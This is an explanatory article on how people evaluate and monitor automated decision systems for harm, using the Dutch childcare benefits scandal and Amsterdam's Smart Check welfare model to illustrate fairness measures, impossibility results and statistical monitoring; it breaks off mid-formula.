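# Human oversight in evaluating automated decision systems and identifying their harms

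## What is an automated decision system, and what does evaluating its outcomes involve?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, rank or flag that influences one. Public authorities use such systems to select benefit claims for fraud checks, sort visa applications and estimate the risk that a child will come to harm. Companies use them to screen job applicants and judge who will repay a loan. Some systems use machine learning to derive rules from past examples, and others apply a checklist written by a person. Many leave the final decision to an official, but they still count as automated decision systems because a flag can change what happens to a person before anyone opens the file. Evaluating such a system involves finding out what happens to the people it assesses, whether any of it harms them, and what should be done as a result.

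### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit in 2005. The state pays it in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. Low-income families can owe a great deal because the benefit covers up to 96 per cent of their childcare costs. From 2011 the government pursued fraud in the scheme increasingly severely, and in 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check.

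Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reconstructed how the model worked, largely from the findings of the Dutch data protection authority. The tax office had built it by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct with others they had classed as incorrect. The model assigned points for several dozen risk factors and added them up to give a risk score. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, and selection alone was enough to suspend the family's payments. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to believe when a "no" raised the score.

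A civil servant, not the model, made the accusation of fraud, with no information about why the parent's score was high. Officials could apply the fraud label however small the error, and the tax office could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. If a labelled parent owed more than €3,000, the office added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and that finding ruled out repayment in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax office also had a financial reason to continue, because it had to show that the money it seized covered the cost of its fraud detection.

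So it is uncertain how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the affair, and the dates support this. Parents were losing benefits over trivial mistakes from the mid-2000s until 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), but the model came into use only in 2013.

The number of people wrongly accused is also unsettled. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, estimates that the tax office treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. By January 2024 the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 parents as victims, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. By March 2026 the number had passed 43,000, out of 69,000 who had come forward, according to *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), a notice on the Dutch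 government's website. The last two figures count people who passed a compensation check, which may have been far too generous. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, drawing on seven insiders and internal memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this and said it could not tell without reassessing every file, according to *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026).

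In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble. Journalists at the broadcaster RTL exposed the affair in 2018, but a parliamentary committee did not call it an unprecedented injustice until December 2020. The cabinet resigned the following month.

### Output, outcome and harm

A system's output is what it returns, here a risk score. The outcome is what then happens to the person, here the suspended payment, the demand for repayment and the lost home. If a high score had led to a phone call about the missing signature, the same output would have had a mild outcome. Testing only the scores' accuracy would therefore have left out most of what mattered to the parents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) makes a finer distinction between prediction,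 recommendation, decision and execution, which helps to locate where a harm enters.

A system harms a person or group when it causes or contributes to a setback to their interests or rights. Harm often begins with a false positive, a person the system wrongly flags. A system's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The Dutch tax office seems to have been both.

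An automated decision system affects the people it decides about and others who bear the consequences with them. In the Dutch case, that includes children. A committee under Mariëtte Hamer concluded that at least 3,532 children had been taken from their families as a result of the financial turmoil, according to NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations*; the earlier DutchNews.nl account gave the number as just over 1,600. The children's legal position is weaker than their parents'. A court in The Hague ruled that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not the children, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The court still held the state liable to three siblings because officials could have foreseen that the whole family would suffer,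 but it treated the family as an exceptional case.

Automated decision systems can cause different kinds of harm, and a method that finds one kind can miss another. The most obvious kind is material, such as the loss of a benefit or a job. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) points to hiring software and to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit still before the American courts. He argues that a model that looks for candidates similar to a firm's current top performers will give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, and so can disadvantage disabled applicants without any data on disability.

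Unequal treatment is a separate harm, since a person can suffer it even when the decision about them is correct. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office still held the second nationality of 1.4 million people in May 2018, four years after it should have deleted the entries. The authority called the practice discriminatory.

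People can lose dignity or privacy without losing money. The Dutch tax office kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled, and the regulator fined it €3.7 million for doing so, according to the news agency AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

A harm can also fall on a group as a whole. Amnesty found that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, Dutch officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. They used an ordinary database search, not the risk model.

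### Single files and whole systems

In case review, a person checks a single decision, before or after it takes effect. System evaluation examines the results of many decisions together to judge the system as a whole. Reviewing cases one at a time does not amount to system evaluation, even when the reviews are careful and numerous.

In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 applications from non-citizens and 9,000 from citizens. In each group, one application in ten lacks a signature. A model flags 80 of the 100 unsigned applications from non-citizens and 90 of the 900 from citizens. An official checks all 170 and correctly finds that every one lacks a signature, and a colleague who rechecked them would agree. Yet the model has flagged 80% of the unsigned applications from non-citizens and only 10% of those from citizens. To notice this disparity, someone has to count the 830 unsigned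 applications that the model didn't flag, which officials never see.

Judges also reviewed cases in the Netherlands, but this did not stop the harm. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted an all-or-nothing reading of the law under which a family lost its whole benefit for a minor infringement. The court apologised in 2021 for having taken "a strict line for too long", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021). Aggregate figures can show patterns that case reviews miss, but somebody still has to read a particular mother's file to establish whether she was entitled to her money.

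The usual terms for people's roles in relation to an automated system describe how closely they are involved in its decisions. A person *in the loop* approves each case before the decision takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and can override or stop it. A person *over the loop* handles no cases, but sets the system's aims and reviews its aggregate results. An organisation can still cause harm even if it has people in all three roles.

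The Dutch civil servants were not really in the loop, because they opened a family's file only after its payments had been suspended, and low-risk applications were approved without any human decision. Over the loop, the tax office had an aim and a result to compare with it, the money recovered. But this kind of review finds only the harms that someone has decided to count, and Amnesty found that the tax office had never assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

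### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation has six steps: choosing what counts as harm, obtaining data, measuring, interpreting, deciding, and remedying. An evaluation done before the system goes into use is usually an impact assessment, and one that tests the system against a stated standard is an audit. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' investigation of the tax office illustrates most of these steps. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published an account of it.

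The Institute began with several dozen complaints of discrimination it received in early 2021, so it asked whether enforcement fell disproportionately on people of foreign descent. Complaints also helped expose Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. The Institute might instead have asked how many families the tax office had wrongly pursued, or how many had lost a home, and each question would have required different data. Evaluators can't use statistics to settle which question to ask, and Amsterdam faced the same difficulty when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

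The Institute requested records on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. Although the tax office cooperated, each of the two sets took about five months to arrive. Because of privacy rules, the records had to stay in the tax office's own computer systems, so the investigators had to work there. The office had never systematically recorded whom it had found guilty of intent or gross negligence, so that information had to come from a manual search of officials' case notes.

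Measurement was the easy part. For each enforcement practice the Institute drew up a table with four cells: people of foreign and of Dutch descent, selected and not selected. It then calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (selected ÷ not selected, foreign descent) ÷ (selected ÷ not selected, Dutch descent)

For the invented office above, with citizenship in place of descent, this gives (80 ÷ 920) ÷ (90 ÷ 8,910), or about 8.6. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The real risk model had a value of 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018. A separate anti-fraud programme called CAF had a value of 16.10 in 2014, about twice the model's, so anyone who examined only the algorithm would have missed the more unequal practice.

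The Institute's tables record whom the tax office selected, but not whose applications contained errors. If the share of applications with errors (the base rate) differed between the groups, that difference would explain part of the gap. The Institute also had to decide how large a gap was significant, and it found little guidance in case law. Using one of the lower ratios, 3.52, it reasoned that if half the population were of foreign descent, 78 of every 100 people selected would be too, which it considered a significant shift. It concluded that there was a *presumption* of indirect discrimination (a seemingly neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage), which is suitably cautious given that the tables don't show error rates.

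The presumption shifted the burden of proof to the tax office, which then had to show, in each complaint the Institute went on to hear, that it had treated that person equally. The decision to change, suspend or scrap a system belongs to someone with authority over it, and measuring its outcomes well does not give an evaluator that authority.

Remedy has been the slowest step. Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), but by February 2026 only 3,348 had received compensation for further damage such as a lost house or job. About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them, and the government asked them to choose a faster route. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that more than 4,000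 people are on waiting lists for municipal help. Remedy also involves sorting people into victims and non-victims, and errors occur there too. Payments to some 20,000 parents are disputed. According to NRC, officials had warned from the start that there were records of letters giving many of these parents a chance to respond, but successive state secretaries blocked the use of those records because they feared seeming to distrust parents again.

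### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will impose duties on the developers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, recruiting staff and deciding who is entitled to public benefits, or AI built into products that EU law already regulates.

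The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for products, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay is meant to give policymakers time to write the standards and guidelines businesses need to comply.

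Until December 2027, anyone who wants to challenge a benefits model in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection and equality law. In 2021, eight years after the risk model came into use, the Dutch regulator used data protection law to fine the tax office €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in the childcare affair.

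## Who decides which errors count as harm?

Any system that sorts people will misclassify some of them, and an evaluator has to decide which mistakes to count and how to compare them between groups. Officials in Amsterdam had to do this when they built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. They began designing it in 2019, spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and abandoned it in November 2023. The record of their work is unusually full because the city gave journalists several versions of the model, its code and its documentation.

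### How Smart Check worked

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and refers it to the investigations department if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to do the caseworker's first review, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

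The technical details come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, wrote its own tests and had city staff run them. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how the features produce a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations by city employees. Any application scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

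The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte. All three approved, but the Participation Council did not. The council's 15 members, who include benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Their criticism led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The members argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

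The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the council about the benefits system. That is unfair to the council, whose letter raised the question of whether the city should score every applicant at all, which no bias test could have answered. The city's later account, in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its objection.

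### Four measures of the same errors

An evaluator measures errors by comparing the model's flags with what people found when they investigated the applications. Besides false positives, this comparison yields true positives, applicants the model rightly flagged; false negatives, applicants it did not flag although their applications warranted investigation; and true negatives, applicants it rightly did not flag.

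Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the first version of Smart Check, before the city corrected it. Converted back into people, they give these figures for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives | 393 | 226 |

An evaluator can count everyone the model flagged, or count only the false positives and divide them by one of several totals:

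| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all innocent people | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

When an application did not warrant investigation, the model still flagged it 44% of the time for non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the time for Dutch applicants. These are the false positive rates. Non-Dutch applicants also fared worse on selection rate and false positive share. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because the model was wrong for about 40% of the Dutch people it flagged and 33% of the non-Dutch. An honest applicant has reason to care about the false positive rate, while an investigator opening a flagged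 file would want to know the false discovery rate.

Both comparisons can be true because the groups' base rates differ. Investigation was warranted for about 47% of Dutch applicants (209 + 261 = 470 of every 1,000) and 60% of non-Dutch applicants (597 of every 1,000). A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be right, but the wrong flags fell on a smaller pool of innocent people. These base rates are not reliable estimates for Amsterdam's welfare applicants, because caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The figures look more like the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although Lighthouse does not say which records they describe.

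The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would carry the same burden of mistaken investigations. It argued that the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. That is a decent reason, but the chosen measure has its own weakness, because it divides mistaken investigations by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch 13.70%, then with the base rates above, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag (137 ÷ 403), against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant (137 ÷ 530).

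*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) contains a decision tree for choosing among such measures, which the city took from the University of Chicago. A team using it first decides whether it cares about who gets selected or who suffers errors. It then decides whether it trusts its labels and whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. A punitive intervention harms people through false positives, while a helpful one harms them through false negatives, when people who need help don't get it. Finally, the team decides whom it is most concerned about. For a punitive system, a team would use the false positive share if it is most concerned about the whole group, the false discovery rate if it is most concerned about flagged people, and the false positive rate if it is most concerned about innocent people.

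The tree is useful because it makes the choice visible, but the people using it have to supply every answer. They also have to check how the handbook defines its terms, because it uses "positive predictive value" for the share of a group that a model selects, whereas statisticians use it for the share of flags that are correct.

### The first test, the correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Specialists reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

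The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The Pulitzer Center reports that the caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, and the team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias.

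They tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases they did the reverse. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are labelled "investigation worthy". Weighting each labelled Western case by 1.25 and each labelled non-Western case by 0.83 brings both totals to about 50, and swapping the weights evens out the unlabelled cases. The model is then less likely to treat a feature as suspicious merely because non-Western applicants often have it.

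This worked in tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over the caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the city had never checked whether applicants had children. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap.

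From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, sets out the human steps that were to follow a flag. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. The pilot still failed. The model sent more people to investigators, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. It was now biased against Dutch nationals and women, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

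Investigations probably increased because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live applications, as labelled cases were far more common in the training data than in practice. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women. A difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should always test whether a gap could be due to chance. Comparing the gap with a fixed threshold instead produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

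De Koning and others wanted about another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Caseworkers, whose errors had also been unequal in the city's test, took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision".

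By June 2025, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists the safeguards against bias among staff, chiefly a second person who checks every decision and optional training on prejudice. Because the second person checks one decision at a time, this review can't show whether women are wrongly flagged more often than men.

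### The impossibility result

Could a better team have satisfied every measure at once? Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that, when base rates differ, it generally could not. Her proof uses a formula that holds for any group:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people warranting investigation whom the model does not flag. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.

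The formula comes from counting false positives. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of innocent people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate. For Smart Check's first version, the rate is about 26% for Dutch applicants (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44) and about 44% for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59).

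If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both must have different false positive rates. The only exceptions are models that never flag anyone wrongly or never flag anyone correctly.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A risk score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that among people who score 0.3, for example, 30% in every group have the predicted property. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who lack the property also get the same average score in each group.

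The theorems do not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger conclusion that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. They rule out complete equality on certain sets of measures, but a more accurate model can still narrow every gap at once. For example, with the base rates of 47% and 60%, a model might catch 80% of the applications that warrant investigation in both groups and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The gap in the false positive rate would then fall from 18 percentage points to zero. The gap in the false discovery rate would fall from 6.3 points to 4.6, though it could not close completely. The gaps in the selection rate and the false positive share would also shrink.

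After the reweighting in Amsterdam, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. This is likely when developers move errors from one group to another without giving the model better information. But a deployer that cites the theorems to excuse a large disparity should first have to show that it could not have made the model more accurate.

### The label is also a choice

All the error measures compare the model's flags with a label, and someone has to choose that label. Smart Check's label recorded whether city staff had thought an application worth investigating, not whether the applicant had committed fraud, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The labels and training data came from past investigations, so they left out everyone caseworkers had never suspected.

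Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city says it consulted, points out that training on old cases reproduces old biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. Yet Amsterdam's first model erred more often against people who were not Dutch nationals, even though caseworkers had erred more often against Dutch nationals. Perhaps caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, so fewer of those investigations found a problem. The model would then have learned to favour applications that resembled those of Dutch people. This is a guess, though the base rates of 47% and 60% would fit it.

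Under the handbook's decision tree, a team that doesn't trust its labels uses methods such as counterfactual fairness instead of error measures. Counterfactual fairness involves testing whether a decision would change if the applicant had, say, a different age. The City of Amsterdam assumes in the handbook that teams can trust the labels in most datasets, and it judged Smart Check by an error measure despite the labels' admitted subjectivity. The reinvestigations in the first test gave the city newer labels, but these still depended on investigators' judgement of what deserves investigation.

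A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an example from American health care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex health needs for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospitals treated that cost as a measure of need. With records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital, the researchers could compare the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were.

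The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme once their scores reached the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who tested it only against cost, its own label, would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that if the hospital had selected equally ill patients equally, the Black share of automatically selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

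An insurer might reasonably predict costs to plan its budget. The same prediction did harm when a hospital used it to decide which patients were ill enough to need help. Noticing the harm required someone to ask what the programme was for.

### Could a law settle the choice?

The argument for leaving these choices to people is that choosing a measure requires a judgment about whose errors matter, and the data can't supply that judgment. Someone could accept this and still argue that people need to choose only once. A legislature could set the groups, the measure and the largest gap allowed, and software could then check every system against them.

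Setting the measure by law and having software apply it has advantages. Once the labels exist, software can compute all of Smart Check's measures almost instantly and repeat the work for any number of groups. A law would also take the choice away from the organisation whose system is being examined. The United States already has a similar rule of thumb for the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The usual minimum is four-fifths. A vote in a legislature would also be more democratic than what happened in Amsterdam, where the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years and settled on a measure.

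The reweighted model would have passed under a statute that protected only nationality, and nobody would have looked at parents. The legislature could add parents to the list, but the same choice would arise for other groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Software can search through such combinations, but chance produces more apparent disparities as the groups get smaller, and someone has to decide which of them justify changing the system.

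The data also changes. The reweighted model met the city's standard on old applications but failed it on new ones. Software can detect when figures shift, but it doesn't check whether the label is the right one. The American hospital algorithm would have passed a statutory test of how accurately it predicted its own label.

The consequences of a flag can also change even if the model does not. If officials replaced home visits with offers of help, the concern would shift from false positives to the people the model missed. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model might use much of the same data as Smart Check, and a law written to minimise false positives would make it worse at finding these residents.

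A legislature could anticipate some of this by enacting a decision tree in place of a single measure. Officials would still have to answer its questions for each system, including whether a home visit counts as a punishment and whether to trust the caseworkers' labels, and answer them again whenever practice changed. A law can usefully set a minimum, and software can check whether a system meets it, but neither can establish that the minimum still captures the harm a particular system does.

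That leaves open who should choose. Amsterdam's Participation Council could get a variable removed but could not stop the project, even though its members included people the model might one day score. The alderman could stop it, but did so only after the pilot had scored nearly 1,600 applications.

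## What can statistical monitoring detect in a running system?

Amsterdam kept measuring during its pilot and so found that the reweighted model failed on live applications. Statistical monitoring continues this measurement for as long as a system is in use. The deployer regularly recalculates selection and error rates for each group and checks whether they have changed. This can detect a large disparity within weeks, but a small disparity in a small group can take years to detect, and monitoring cannot detect harms that nobody records.

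### From the decision log to a named person

Monitoring starts with a log in which the deployer records, for each decision, the input data, the model version, the score, the official's final decision and, where the law allows, the person's demographic group. Without this log, investigators have to search case notes by hand, as they did at the Dutch tax office.

The deployer then joins each decision to what officials later learned, such as whether an investigation found an error or a borrower repaid. This can take a long time. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a test on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers fed screenings from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 into monitoring software in date order, as if they were arriving live. The first definite outcomes became available only after two years. The software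 then needed less than a month to establish that the tool was unfair, because the false positive rates of African-American and European-American defendants quickly diverged. By then the county had screened nearly everyone in the data, though the researchers consider the two-year wait a minor problem because such tools stay in use for a long time.

Next, the deployer calculates the rates for each group, with a margin of error. If a model wrongly flags 10 of 200 people, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. *Fairmetrics* (2025) presents a software package that calculates such margins and criticises existing fairness software for giving figures without them.

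The deployer compares these rates with a baseline, such as the rate at launch, another group's rate, or the error rate of the caseworkers who did the job before. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that continually adding new data to the baseline is risky because cases from after a change enter the comparison and make later cases look normal. An error rate that rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month goes from 4% to 5% in ten months without any month looking unusual beside the previous one.

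A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it can make an injustice that was there from the start part of the standard for later comparisons. The Dutch risk model's odds ratio fell between 2014 and 2018 but stayed far above 1, so a tax office that used 2014 as its baseline would have recorded an improvement.

If a gap exceeds a limit set in advance, the software sends an alarm to a named person. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a model that has got worse, a broken data feed or a stricter team of investigators. The recipient therefore needs access to the files and the authority to suspend the system.

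### Shifts in the inputs and in what they mean

Error rates can change only because different people start applying. In a hypothetical welfare office, a model wrongly flags 3% of applicants who are employees and 13% of those who are self-employed, whose incomes are irregular. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the model wrongly flags 4% of applicants overall. If that share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 5%, although the rate within each group stays the same.

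Software can detect this shift in the input data from the applications alone, without waiting for outcomes. One common measure is the population stability index, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes as widely used in credit scoring. It adds up the following quantity over all categories of applicant:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

For the welfare office, the total is about 0.08. Lenders commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so an office that followed their convention would ignore a doubling of its self-employed applicants.

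The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Suppose a new law removes the requirement to sign an application. People leave the signature box blank as often as before, so the inputs look the same, but every flag for a missing signature is now wrong. An official who had read the new law would know this on the first day, but software can detect it only once the outcomes come in.

Many distribution shifts do no harm. To avoid alarms about these, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's average error since launch with its error under conditions in which it was known to work well, and raises an alarm only if the average is too far above that baseline. Averaging since launch makes the monitor slow to detect a late deterioration. If the error rate is 4% for 20 months and then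 8% for five months, the average rises to only 4.8%.

### How many cases a small gap needs

Suppose the office's model wrongly flags 5% of single parents and 4% of other applicants. These are false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. The number of cases needed to detect the gap depends on how much risk of error the office accepts. By convention, it might accept a 5% chance of an alarm when there is no gap (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of an alarm when the gap is real (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

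n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen level and power. With rates of 5% and 4%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,735 cases per group. If 200 single parents apply each month, the office needs almost three years to collect that many cases. In that time, the extra percentage point will have caused about 67 more single parents to be wrongly flagged.

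Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, large gaps show much sooner:

| Rates compared | Cases needed per group | Time at 200 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 6,735 | 34 months |
| 6% and 4% | 1,858 | 9 months |
| 8% and 4% | 549 | under 3 months |
| 10% and 4% | 280 | about 6 weeks |

A much larger comparison group shortens the wait somewhat. If the office has records for very many other applicants, it needs about 3,700 single parents to detect the smallest gap, but collecting that many still takes a year and a half. Monitoring smaller subgroups takes longer. For disabled single parents, at 20 applications a month and with an equally small comparison group, the office would need 28 years.

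### Checking every month

If an office tests only that month's cases each month, with 200 cases per group, each test has about an 8% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 4%. That is barely more than the test's 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap.

False alarms also accumulate. When nothing is wrong, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of raising at least one false alarm in the year. An office that also tests ten input features every month should expect about six more. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) traces the problem to classical tests, which assume the sample size was fixed before anyone saw the data. Yet monitoring software typically uses default thresholds meant for a single experiment, according to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. Staff who have chased several false alarms will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

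If the office knows its schedule in advance, it can divide the 5% by the number of reviews, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. Each of twelve reviews then uses a significance level of about 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm over the year stays at or below 5%. This makes each test less sensitive, so the office would need about 11,800 cases per group instead of 6,735 to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at any one review.

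A sequential test lets the office look as often as it likes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one around an imaginary sceptic who bets that a system treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, the auditor draws one new case from each group, and she places her bet before seeing the results. Applied to wrongful flags, her wealth changes like this:

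new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (a − b)]

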